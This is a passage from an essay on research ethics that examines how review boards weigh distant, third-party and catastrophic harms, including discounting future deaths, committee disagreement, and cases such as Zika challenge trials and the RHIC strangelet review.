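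The ex post version works poorly for disasters. In the invented study, each of the 100,000 people faces the same risk as one of the neighbours, but either all of them will die or all will survive. If we discount each complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, and never add complaints up, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths counts for no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. That is very hard to accept in a review of dangerous research. Contractualism therefore gives a board some reason to disregard trivial losses when a life is at stake, but not to disregard deaths because the risk is spread out.

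### When someone else makes the last choice

Many harms from research happen only because of what other people do later. A criminal may misuse a technique, or a government may base a cruel policy on a finding. Sometimes nobody chooses the overall result, as when one insurer after another stops covering people with a certain gene.

Someone else's later choice reduces the researcher's responsibility most when that person acts freely and knowingly, and the researcher neither encouraged the act nor had reason to expect it. A chemistry teacher is not responsible if a former pupil poisons an uncle ten years later. But if the pupil had explained the plan and asked about the dose, the teacher would share the blame for answering. Similarly, courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the legal chain of causation, but they do so less readily if the defendant should have foreseen the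 crime and guarded against it.

By this standard, a government that decides after open debate takes over much of the responsibility, at least where the people affected can vote to reverse the decision. The insurers take over less, because if every company faces the same financial pressure, their response may be nearly as predictable as a drug's side effect.

Responsibility matters when we decide whom to blame or punish. A board deciding whether to approve a study also needs to know how many people are likely to be hurt if it does. Suppose a study will save 5 lives but describes a technique that a criminal could use to kill 1,000 people. The chance that somebody will do so is 0.2 per cent without the study and 1 per cent with it, so the study adds 8 expected deaths (0.8 per cent of 1,000). A member who halves this because the criminal shares the responsibility would count only 4 and approve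 the study, although the expected number of added deaths is still 8. The calculation already allows for most potential criminals choosing not to act.

Another mistake Parfit described is dividing a harm among the people who contribute to it. Suppose five people are about to save 100 lives. A sixth could join them, which would not change the result, or save 10 other people alone. If she joined, her equal share of the credit would be about 17 lives, so joining looks better, yet 10 more people will live if she works alone. A board can make the same mistake when it divides blame into shares.

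On one respectable view, killing people is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing them. A board that accepts this view might tolerate a higher risk of misuse than of a leak from the laboratory. But because the view concerns what may justify a harm, not its size, the board would still need an honest estimate of the deaths before applying it. The board would also have to explain why publishing the technique is more like failing to stop a killer than helping one.

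SACHRP, the US advisory committee that recommended counting only harms that follow directly from research, doesn't apply its test consistently to later choices. In one of its examples, a volunteer infects a relative, whose treatment then causes a rare toxic reaction. The committee would count the infection but not the reaction, because the treatment caused it. In another, participants in an HIV prevention study overestimate how well the experimental method protects them and take more sexual risks. The committee would let a review board consider the danger to their partners, although that danger also depends on someone else's free choice. The second approach is better, because if infected relatives often need a dangerous treatment, that danger is part of the harm to them from the study.

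The case is harder when somebody else would do the same damage anyway. Say two laboratories are about to publish the same dangerous method, and the harm will be the same whether one or both publish. Each laboratory's review board could say that its approval makes no difference. Parfit originally answered that each may still act wrongly as part of the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. He later withdrew the claim that we ever need to appeal to the effects of what people do together, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988).

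A board often does not need that appeal, because it seldom knows what the other board will decide. The claim that someone else would have done it anyway excuses approval only as far as the evidence supports that claim. If publication would cause 100 expected deaths and there is a 30 per cent chance that the other board will refuse, approval adds 30 expected deaths.

### People who never agreed

Third parties have not consented to the risk, which is a reason to protect them more than volunteers, as Hausman argued in calling for stricter standards. Volunteers can refuse a risk or leave the study, and they may be paid, as in one malaria study that gave them $2,300 for about 40 days.

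In 2016, scientists in the United States were considering whether to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The volunteers could have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes, and researchers still knew little about it. In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (2017), a panel chaired by the bioethicist Seema Shah held that risks to third parties "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero", because third parties generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or consent.

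The panel thought that such a trial might be justifiable if volunteers and bystanders were adequately protected, according to a summary from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. But field trials of candidate vaccines were already planned, and it was not clear that deliberately infecting people would speed up an effective vaccine enough to justify the risk.

Drawing on this experience, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues proposed a new kind of review in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (*Science*, 2018). As UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* describes it, research funders would watch for two warning signs: a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and a contentious risk combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances, as the value of the Zika trial depended on progress elsewhere. For such proposals, a small group from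 a national pool of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, policy experts and patient representatives would judge the trial's merit, recommend precautions such as housing volunteers in hotels while they are infectious, and publish its opinion.

Publication would give bystanders a chance to learn about the risk, which partly makes up for the consent they can't give. But the proposal covers people a trial could endanger directly. It would do little about harm caused years later by someone's use of the findings, unless the trial also showed one of the warning signs.

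The panel's standard needs to account for the total harm as well as limit the risk to each person. If a trial gave each of ten million city residents a one in a million chance of dying, each resident's risk would be near zero, similar to what people accept on a long drive, but about ten residents would die.

Not everyone thinks missing consent matters as much for bystanders as for participants. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that researchers normally need participants' consent before exposing them to substantial risks because they use participants as a means to the study's goals, and that they don't use bystanders in this way. But Hanser (2020), in *Risky research and bystander consent*, thinks we can't quickly dismiss the idea that bystanders have strong rights against researchers. Even if Walen is right about when researchers need consent, his distinction doesn't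 make a bystander's death a smaller harm than a participant's.

Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that researchers could not get everyone's consent. Almost any trial affects outsiders, if only by making it harder to park near the clinic, and if all of them had to agree, one refusal would stop it. We do not require such consent in ordinary life. Suppose that driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on a downstairs neighbour. If the pedestrians and the neighbour each had a veto, neither driving nor staying at home would be permissible.

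Steel holds that a democratic community already gives collective permission through its laws, so researchers who follow the law have the permission they need. This is a sensible answer to the demand that each person at risk have a veto. But Steel also notes that US rules set no specific limit on risks to people outside a study, so compliance shows very little about whether anyone has considered those risks. People in other countries and people not yet born also had no vote on the rules.

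### Harm to a group

Harm from genetic and other data-heavy research can be spread across many people, depend on others' choices and fall on people who never consented. For example, a 2019 study looked for genetic variants associated with same-sex sexual behaviour. The participants had consented to research, but gay and bisexual people outside the study had not, and some of them could suffer if employers or governments misused the results.

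In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2023), Chapman, Quinn and colleagues call for researchers and IRBs to consider group harm systematically and for participants to hear about it before they consent. They also ask regulators to reconsider when a board may waive consent. Chapman explained to Kusterbeck that the US rules require researchers to tell participants about benefits to others but not about risks to others, and that the test for waiving consent covers only risks to the subjects. The paper started a debate that filled much of an issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics* in February 2025.

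Chapman and colleagues concede that somebody would have to define "minimal" risk to a group. For individuals, minimal risk is no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. Applying that definition to each member of the group separately would miss the ten deaths in the city.

An editorial in the same issue, *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), accepts that group harms are real but opposes making IRBs responsible for them or relying on consent. Someone who refuses to take part is still exposed if enough other members of the group agree. It can also be unclear who belongs to the group, and analysts can create new groups by sorting data in a new way. Waeiss and colleagues would make researchers the main safeguard, with help from peers who question them about possible harms before funding arrives.

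Participants can't protect the rest of their group by refusing to take part, which is a strong objection to treating a longer consent form as protection. It also makes it more important that someone other than the participants assesses the risk. Researchers know their own work best, but they have an interest in seeing it go ahead. *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (2025) calls for structural, justice-oriented solutions instead.

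Reviewers can take group harm seriously without rejecting many studies. Sara Meeder, who directs human research protections at a New York hospital, told Kusterbeck that a board should help researchers find ways to reduce the harm. Consulting the group can reveal harms that outsiders wouldn't think of. Maya Sabatello, a professor of medical sciences, found that some deaf people who use sign language feared that others would use their data to try to eliminate their community. Some harms may be too diffuse to address in these ways. In *Gene Editing, "Cultural Harms," and Oversight Mechanisms*, Parens (2017) reluctantly doubted whether oversight of gene editing could take account of harm to a culture as well as physical harm.

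Research ethicists call the good that a study may do for society its social value. The title of another 2025 commentary, *Collective Risks and the Social Disvalue of Research*, provides a term for the harm a study may do to society. Its abstract begins with the Belmont Report's recognition that research can affect families and society as well as subjects. If a board counts a slightly lower risk of disease for each of a million strangers as social value, it should count a slightly higher risk for each of a million others as social disvalue.

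## Applying a discount in a committee whose members disagree

Members of a review board can have different discount rates. Multi-stakeholder review deliberately brings together people who represent different interests, disciplines or publics. A virologist, a patient and a local resident may disagree about how much a death in 50 years' time should count, and the way they combine their views can decide the outcome.

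Suppose three members review the invented study. They agree that it would save 5 lives in 10 years' time and cause an expected 10 deaths in 50 years' time. But one member doesn't discount at all, another discounts at 2 per cent a year and the third at 5 per cent.

| Discounting used | Lives saved, after discounting | Expected deaths, after discounting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member at 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 | Reject |
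| Member at 2% | 4.1 | 3.7 | Approve |
| Member at 5% | 3.1 | 0.9 | Approve |
| Average of the three rates (2.33%) | 4.0 | 3.2 | Approve |
| Average of the three discount factors | 4.1 | 4.9 | Reject |

A majority vote approves the study by two to one. Averaging the rates also leads to approval, but averaging the discount factors leads to rejection. All these methods treat the members equally, so the board can't choose between them on the basis of fairness between members.

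The two averages differ because discounting compounds. At the average rate of 2.33 per cent, a harm 50 years away keeps 32 per cent of its weight. At the members' own rates, it keeps 100, 37 and 9 per cent, which average 49 per cent.

Averaging the rates also gives a lot of influence to any member with an extremely high one. If the most impatient member chose 50 per cent instead of 5, the average rate would be about 17 per cent, and the distant deaths would count for almost nothing. If the board averaged the discount factors instead, the average for those deaths would fall only from 49 to 46 per cent, and the board would still reject the study.

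### An average that falls with time

A board that averages discount factors behaves like a person whose discount rate falls as the delay grows:

| Delay | Average weight left | Constant yearly rate that leaves the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 2.3% |
| 10 years | 81% | 2.1% |
| 50 years | 49% | 1.5% |
| 100 years | 38% | 1.0% |
| 200 years | 34% | 0.5% |

For a harm one year away, the three members contribute almost equally to the average. For a harm 50 years away, the member who doesn't discount contributes 69 per cent of the total. At 200 years that share is 98 per cent, because the others give the harm almost no weight. The combined discount rate eventually approaches the lowest individual rate, as *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) explains.

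The economist Martin Weitzman used this method to derive a falling discount rate. As Millner and Heal explain in *Discounting by committee* (2018), he collected opinions about the right rate, treated them as uncertain estimates of one true rate, and averaged the discount factors.

Averaging the members' discount factors makes sense when they disagree about a fact. Suppose the three members differ only about the yearly chance that some unrelated disaster will wipe out humanity before the harm occurs, and each is equally likely to be right. The average discount factor is then the probability that anyone will be alive to suffer the harm. The board averaged probabilities in the same way when two experts disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

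A member who thinks that later deaths matter less is making an ethical judgment, not an estimate. Millner and Heal cite Freeman and Groom's 2015 objection that opinions about overall discount rates mix ethical views with forecasts of economic growth. If the members disagree about ethics, the average of their discount rates is only a compromise, and a board needs some reason to think it fair.

Asking members for their reasons before averaging their rates would therefore help. The member who chose 5 per cent may be thinking of economic growth, which is not a direct reason to discount deaths, or of a future cure, which belongs in the estimate of the probability of harm. Once the board has removed both from the discount rate, it may find much less disagreement. This is the best reply to the objection that a board can't discount because its members disagree on the rate.

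Some disagreement will remain, as it does among economists. When Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists about pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). A minority gave much higher rates, which raised the mean. A board using any of these three rates would reject the invented study, because its break-even rate is about 1.75 per cent.

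The economists were experts in appraising public projects, which gives them no special authority on how much a stranger's death should matter. But the survey suggests that 5 per cent is a high rate for pure time preference, even by the standards of a profession that discounts routinely.

### Decisions that reverse by themselves

A board that averages discount factors can also reverse a decision without learning anything new. Suppose a laboratory asks today for permission to release a modified organism in ten years. The release would save 5 lives immediately and cause an expected 9 deaths 40 years later. Using the average factors, the three members count 4.1 discounted lives saved against 4.4 discounted deaths and refuse. If the laboratory asks again on the day of the release, they count 5 lives saved against 4.8 discounted deaths and approve.

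The member who doesn't discount would refuse on both dates, and the other two would approve on both, so the committee's reversal comes entirely from the way it combines their views.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group can't generally avoid this problem. Their theorem applies when members must choose a shared sequence of outcomes and each discounts at a constant rate, but not all at the same one. It assumes that the group ranks the possible sequences on a single, smoothly varying scale, and prefers one sequence to another whenever every member does. If the ranking also stays the same when all the outcomes shift earlier or later together, it must follow only one member's preferences.

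Jackson and Yariv also tested such compromises in laboratory experiments, in which participants chose payments for other people who discounted at different rates. About three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, becoming less patient when the payments were close, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. The participants were not IRB members, but the result suggests that people can produce these reversals without using a formula.

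*Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which means that the best plan today is still the best plan later, from time invariance, which means that preferences don't depend on the calendar date. Someone who discounts at a constant rate has both properties, but a group may have to give one up. According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016), a group can still be time consistent, despite the theorem, if each member's influence changes over time in the right way.

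In the organism example, the member who doesn't discount would need about 41 per cent of the influence on the day of the release, and the member who discounts at 5 per cent would need only 25 per cent. The board would then refuse on both dates. But members who had joined in the meantime would have little reason to accept unequal influence based on an earlier board's views about the future. Millner and Heal therefore expect each new committee to start afresh.

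For most reviews this is a minor problem, because the board decides once and can't undo an approval once the germ has escaped. It is more serious when a board approves early work on the condition that it will refuse a dangerous later step. In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) found that such plans are at least "renegotiation proof", meaning that a later majority may want to abandon the plan, but no alternative will suit everyone. A board could therefore protect an important condition by requiring unanimous agreement to remove it, although this would also make a mistaken condition hard to remove.

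### Whether voting works better

With only two options and an odd number of members, a majority vote always gives an answer. With three options, it may go round in a circle. Suppose the same three members have to choose between three research programmes:

| Programme | Lives saved | Total at 0% | Total at 2% | Total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 now and 104 in 50 years | 130 | 64.6 | 35.1 |
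| B | 100 in 25 years and 20 in 50 years | 120 | 68.4 | 31.3 |
| C | 6 now and 100 in 25 years | 106 | 67.0 | 35.5 |

Programme A beats B with the votes of the members who discount at 0 and 5 per cent. B beats C with the votes of those at 0 and 2 per cent, and C beats A with the votes of those at 2 and 5 per cent. If the board votes on two programmes and then compares the winner with the third, the chair can choose the final winner by setting the order of the votes.

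Jackson and Yariv show that cycles like this can arise under any voting rule that respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one member, unless the range of options is severely limited. A choice between approval and refusal is limited enough to prevent such cycles, but a choice between several study designs may not be.

Millner and Heal describe a different situation in which voting works well. A series of committees manages a public asset, such as a natural resource, with each deciding only how much of it to use at that moment. Members disagree about pure time preference but value consumption in the same way, and they can predict how later committees will behave. If each committee votes, the outcome is the plan the member with the median rate would have chosen.

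If each committee instead maximises a weighted sum of its members' preferences, it would like its successors to be patient but can't bind them, so the impatient members strongly influence every decision. In the simplest version of the model, which uses the survey of economists, these committees behave as if they had a rate of 1.15 per cent, compared with the median rate of 0.53 per cent for committees that vote. If a weighted-sum committee could commit its successors to one person's plan, it would choose someone with a rate close to zero.

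In this model, a majority of members always prefers the voting outcome. Voting often does better even by the measure the other committees use, especially when the asset earns a low return, but the weighted sum can do better when the return is high.

This argument supports voting on a standard rate better than it supports voting on each dangerous study. Governments revise their discount rates every few years, much as the committees in the model keep adjusting how much they use. Successive review boards can't adjust the release of a germ by degrees in this way.

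### Disagreeing about the danger as well

So far the members have agreed on the size and likelihood of the harm. If they disagree about facts as well as values, a group can reject a study that every member supports. Suppose one member of a two-person panel thinks the invented study has a 1 in 4,000 chance of killing 100,000 people but discounts at 5 per cent. The other puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and doesn't discount.

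| View | Expected deaths | Lives saved, after discounting | Expected deaths, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member at 5% | 25 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Member at 0% | 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Average probability and average discount factors | 13 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Both members would approve the study, but the panel would reject it if it averaged their probabilities and their discount factors separately.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers groups that combine members' probabilities separately from their values, then choose the option with the highest expected value. If such a group also keeps any probability on which everyone agrees, it will sometimes override a unanimous choice, unless one member always gets their way.

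Jackson and Yariv compare their theorem with later work by Philippe Mongin. He showed that, under some additional conditions, a group can't combine its members' differing probabilities into one representative probability while respecting unanimous preferences and giving more than one member a say.

These results don't show that the panel was wrong to reject the study. The two members approved it for incompatible reasons. One relied on a discount rate that the other rejected, and the other relied on a probability that the first thought far too low. If they compromised on both the discount rate and the probability, each would reject the study too. Their unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a board should find out why members agree as well as why they disagree.

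### How real committees weigh risks

Many boards never combine explicit estimates. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of the reviews but didn't compare risks and benefits in half of them. They were reviewing ordinary medical research, where the comparison should be easier than for a disaster 50 years away. A board that skips the comparison can still discount a harm, but nobody will be able to see by how much.

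For *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*, Klitzman (2013) interviewed leaders of 34 IRBs, out of 60 he contacted, and 12 other members and administrators. Boards differed in whether and how they considered social risks and in how much weight they gave them. They also struggled to balance those risks against risks to individuals. The interviewees' accounts may differ from what happens in meetings, and the boards that agreed to take part may not be typical. Still, the interviews suggest that boards already give social risks different weights without having chosen a discount rate.

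IRB members often rely on intuition when they weigh risks and benefits. They can't avoid it completely, because data can't measure how bad it is to lose one's privacy. But they can check their intuitions by looking up how often a harm occurs, comparing the harm with others they have already classified, and giving reasons that colleagues can challenge. Reviewers who do this may still disagree, but they will better understand what they disagree about.

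Intuition is least reliable for very small probabilities. In ordinary life we can treat a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 10 trillion chance as zero. But the bioethicist Steel argues in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* (2026) that the difference matters if the research might start a global pandemic, and that people probably can't feel this difference. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the first probability means 10 expected deaths and the second means almost none.

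Discussion doesn't necessarily correct these errors. In *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research*, Coleman compares how IRBs assess risk with how juries deliberate, and argues that both processes have considerable flaws. A board may therefore agree on a number without good grounds for it.

### When "speculative" only means "I disagree"

A member can dismiss another member's concern as "speculative" without examining it. For instance, a laboratory scientist may call a possible outbreak speculative but count an equally uncertain cure as a reason to approve the study. A formal discount for speculative harms would make the word more powerful, because any harm the committee agreed to call speculative would count for less.

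The best reply to anyone who calls a harm speculative is to require them to say which step lacks evidence. The board should apply the same test to the benefits. Without a specific objection, the board has no reason to lower its estimate.

A dispute about two treatments shows how easily an ethics committee can accept one side's view. In 2002, American heart specialists' guidelines recommended the drug clopidogrel for patients who couldn't take aspirin because of bleeding, and gave the evidence the highest grade. Other doctors thought aspirin with a drug to protect the stomach would be safer, and proposed a trial to compare the two. Their ethics committee at first refused approval because of the guidelines. When the trial went ahead, aspirin with the protective drug was far better at preventing further bleeding.

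Lie, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative effectiveness research*, use this case to argue that when experts disagree, a committee should find out the range of expert opinion and work out what the disagreement implies for the people at risk. It shouldn't pick one group of experts, judge the science for itself or declare the risk unknowable. They add that the committee would have been wrong simply to trust the researchers, who worked at its own institution, even though the researchers turned out to be right.

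In the simplest case, one expert says that treatment A harms 1 per cent of patients and treatment B 2 per cent, while another says the opposite. If both experts are equally credible, a patient has no reason to prefer either treatment, and choosing between them at random adds no risk. But if some experts think A is slightly safer and others think it is much more dangerous, the board can't assume that the opinions cancel out.

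Lie and colleagues also give an example where they think the choice depends on a patient's attitude to risk. The experts estimate the risk of harm at 0.5 and 3 per cent for A, and at 2 and 1 per cent for B. But B has both the lower average and the lower worst-case estimate, so only a patient who liked to gamble would have reason to choose A. A board should compare the averages and worst cases before attributing a disagreement to people's attitudes to risk.

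Their method needs adjusting for unfamiliar dangers. They define recognised experts as professional societies or groups at leading institutions, and exclude individuals with idiosyncratic opinions. This works for heart drugs, which thousands of doctors have studied. With a new technology, the first person to notice a danger may be working alone, so a board should also consider a lone objector's concern if it describes a specific mechanism that others can test.

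### Different boards, different verdicts

If each board chooses its own discount, identical studies may get different verdicts, which is unfair to researchers and can be dangerous to everyone else. Suppose a laboratory needs the approval of only one of five boards, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of approving. The chance that at least one will approve is about 83 per cent, even though each board would probably refuse.

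Boards already disagree, and keeping their discounts unstated doesn't make them more consistent. If they published the rates they used, researchers and regulators could at least see why the verdicts differed. Huang and Wittmayer, who study how universities govern research ethics, suggest a shared collection of anonymised dilemmas so that committees can learn from each other's difficult cases. That would help boards treat similar cases alike, but it wouldn't stop the most permissive of the five boards from approving the study. When a danger could spread beyond one institution, a common rule or a single decision is safer.

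### Precise totals and uncertain inputs

A result such as 4.9 deaths against 4.1 lives looks more exact than the evidence behind it, and anyone who wants a particular verdict may be able to get it by adjusting an input slightly. Critics of discounting therefore have reason to worry that a formula will hide a contestable judgement.

Steel proposes a formula for a related question, whether a study's benefits to society justify the risks to its participants. He divides the participants' expected health losses by society's expected health gains and requires the result to be below 1. For a trial that deliberately infected 36 people with COVID-19, each with a 0.0025 per cent risk of death, the expected loss is 0.0009 lives. A 1 in 300 million chance of preventing 2 per cent of the roughly 15 million excess deaths in the pandemic's first two years would justify that loss.

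The formula assumes that the study has already passed other ethical tests and benefits society overall. But whether it does can depend on a tiny probability. If the same trial had a 1 in 300 million chance of causing 300,000 deaths, the expected harm to society would cancel the expected benefit, and no board could reliably distinguish that chance from 1 in 30 million.

A committee can use numbers to find out which uncertainties matter. In the hypothetical study, a member who doesn't discount would reject if the chance of 100,000 deaths were above 1 in 20,000. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the cut-off is about 1 in 9,100, and at 5 per cent it is about 1 in 2,800. The choice among these rates therefore changes the cut-off by a factor of up to about seven, while the experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 1,000.

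All three members approve if the chance is 1 in a million and reject if it is 1 in 1,000. Their different discount rates lead them to disagree only when the chance is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,800. Unless the evidence points to that range, the board will do more good by investigating the probability than by arguing about the rate.

### If every remote harm counts fully

Giving remote harms full weight also causes practical problems. A board that tried to trace every possible consequence would never finish its review, and patients may suffer or die while useful research is delayed.

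In the trade article *Working with social-behavioral researchers*, the commentator Oakes says that boards reviewing social research rely on imagined worst cases and then make researchers take steps to prevent them. He thinks this is understandable, because the boards lack data, but it angers the researchers.

A board that treats an imagined worst case as certain gives the harm far more than full weight, because it ignores how unlikely most imagined disasters are. A board can also give every possible harm full weight without investigating each one for equally long. A few minutes may be enough to check whether anyone has a credible account of how a harm could happen.

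Seedall, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) recommend this kind of selective effort in *Criteria for ethical review by RECs in emerging technology research*, a report for an EU-funded project. They drew on a literature review, a survey of committee members and an expert workshop, and found that many committees lacked the scope, expertise or resources to review technologies such as climate engineering. They want committees to identify high-risk projects, match the depth of review to the risk, and continue ethical reflection on the riskiest projects after approval.

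A short screening question could save time. If a board reviews 1,000 studies a year, one extra hour on each takes 1,000 hours. If the question identifies ten studies that need 20 hours each, those reviews take 200 hours. However, it might miss another study that needs a longer review. Huang and Wittmayer also suggest reviewing projects in stages when their risks change, although they acknowledge that repeated reviews may slow research.

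### Procedures for reaching a decision

The simplest way to handle disagreement over the discount rate is to calculate the result at several rates. If the verdict is the same at 0, 2 and 5 per cent, members don't need to agree on a rate. If it changes, the committee can report the break-even rate and explain whether it chose a rate above or below it. But someone has to set the range, and including a very high rate can make almost any distant harm count for almost nothing. A committee considering deaths should therefore always include zero and require a separate justification for every higher rate.

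Voting separately on facts and values would help when the verdict remains in doubt. Members could first estimate the probability of the harm with help from experts, then decide how much weight a long-delayed death deserves. A toxicologist would have more authority than a local resident on the first question but not on the second. Separate votes would also make it harder for members to present an ethical objection as a finding about the evidence.

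As in the two-person panel, separate votes can lead a group to reject a study that every member wanted to approve. Such a result shouldn't automatically cancel the votes, but the board should review the members' reasons before deciding. It should also record the estimates and the final verdict, so that a later board can tell whether new evidence would have changed the result.

Boards would decide more consistently if they referred the general questions to a policy body. A national body could set a default discount rate for deaths, or prohibit discounting them, and specify which dangers local boards must refer. It could also give affected people more of a say than a university board can, which is one reason Hausman wanted wider harms handled elsewhere. Local boards would still have to assess the facts of each study, and they would need the national body's answer before the researchers lost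 their funding or started work without waiting for the board.

Steel argues that a review committee should ask whether a study is good enough to go ahead, while a large funder is better placed to ask whether another study would do more good with the same money. A committee can reject a risky project but can't order a safer one in its place, whereas a funder can move the money to a safer project. This division of labor works for dangerous research only if the funder also examines the danger, instead of assuming that the ethics committee has done so.

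None of these procedures can include people who are not yet born, even when the committee is voting on how much to discount their deaths. Millner and Heal note that later decision-makers have no say in today's debates about discounting, so the future matters only as far as current members care about it.

A board could appoint one member to speak for them. In the three-person example, a fourth member who didn't discount would turn a 2 to 1 vote for approval into a tie. An IRB normally needs a majority to approve a study, so this one would not be approved. The average of the four rates would be 1.75 per cent, almost exactly the break-even rate. One appointment could therefore decide the review, so it matters who chooses the representative and what instructions they receive.

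Future people also have more than one interest. The invented study would save some of them and kill others, and another study might prevent the next pandemic, so a representative who opposed every risky project would serve them badly. The representative should make sure that the board counts late benefits and late harms by the same standard, and should question any discount that a member can't justify.

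Experience with outside members suggests that giving future people a representative on the committee may not achieve much by itself. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes studies at academic health centres in which non-scientists and members from outside the institution felt ill prepared to contribute and not respected. By contrast, the 28 non-scientists on the National Institutes of Health's 14 boards said they contributed actively and their colleagues listened to them. A representative for future people would need training, access to independent experts and the right to record a written objection. Without these, the other members could outvote the representative and still cite the seat as proof that they had considered the future.

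## How reviews handled experiments that might cause a catastrophe

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded from their calculations that it couldn't. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nothing in the calculations supports Compton's figure. He also found that hardly anyone had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

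### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but mentioned another "speculative but quite respectable possibility", that the collider might make strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter that might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries that followed. He then joined three other physicists in reviewing the danger.

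*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three possible disasters. The collider might make a black hole, tip empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything, or make a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, that converted the Earth into strange matter. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter was stable, very small lumps of it could last, a collision could produce one, and the lump had a negative charge, which would let it attract nuclei and grow. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

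They also used the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space have been colliding with one another and with the Moon for billions of years, so similar collisions have already happened naturally. Over ten years RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions, whereas about 10^47 comparable ones have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. If such collisions could destroy empty space, one of them would almost certainly have done so.

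The argument is weaker for strangelets. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times without destroying the Moon. But a strangelet made there would be moving fast and might break up before it could grow, while RHIC would collide gold nuclei head-on and might make one that was nearly at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into new stars and make them explode, so the small number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. Even this argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do damage in a laboratory. The three physicists conceded that someone could always invent a hypothesis that their argument did not rule out, but they considered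 the experiment safe beyond reasonable doubt.

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory. They explicitly declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability against the severity. They effectively gave the catastrophe zero weight because they thought physics ruled it out. This is a judgement about probability rather than a discount, and zero is the correct weight if the physics is right. But if a small doubt about the physics remained, somebody had to weigh it against the death of everyone on Earth, which the reviewers did not do.

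### From a small probability to expected deaths

Kent made the comparison. He multiplied the published limits on the risk by the 6 billion people then alive:

| Limit on the chance of disaster over ten years | Source | Greatest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |
| 1 in 50 million | Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, main limit | 120 |
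| 1 in 500,000 | Jaffe and colleagues, more cautious assumptions | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 |

These numbers are upper limits set by the survival of the Moon and stars, which is also consistent with a risk of zero. Kent asked whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk was as high as the limit. A risk of 1 in 50 million, multiplied by the world's population at the time, came to about 120 expected deaths. Kent thought that the government would never have authorised a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people, so he did not find that limit reassuring by itself. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told a journalist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

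The multiplication is sound, but it doesn't show that RHIC's expected harm was 120 deaths. To estimate that, a reviewer would have to combine the limit with the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent deliberately left those reasons aside. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent listed ways in which strangelets might escape the cosmic-ray limits, and noted that these escape routes did not affect the theoretical arguments.

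The first version of the Brookhaven review described limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the risk of catastrophe as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested a possible explanation for this mistake. On the review's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but not a small one, and even a small risk of destroying the Earth would be intolerable.

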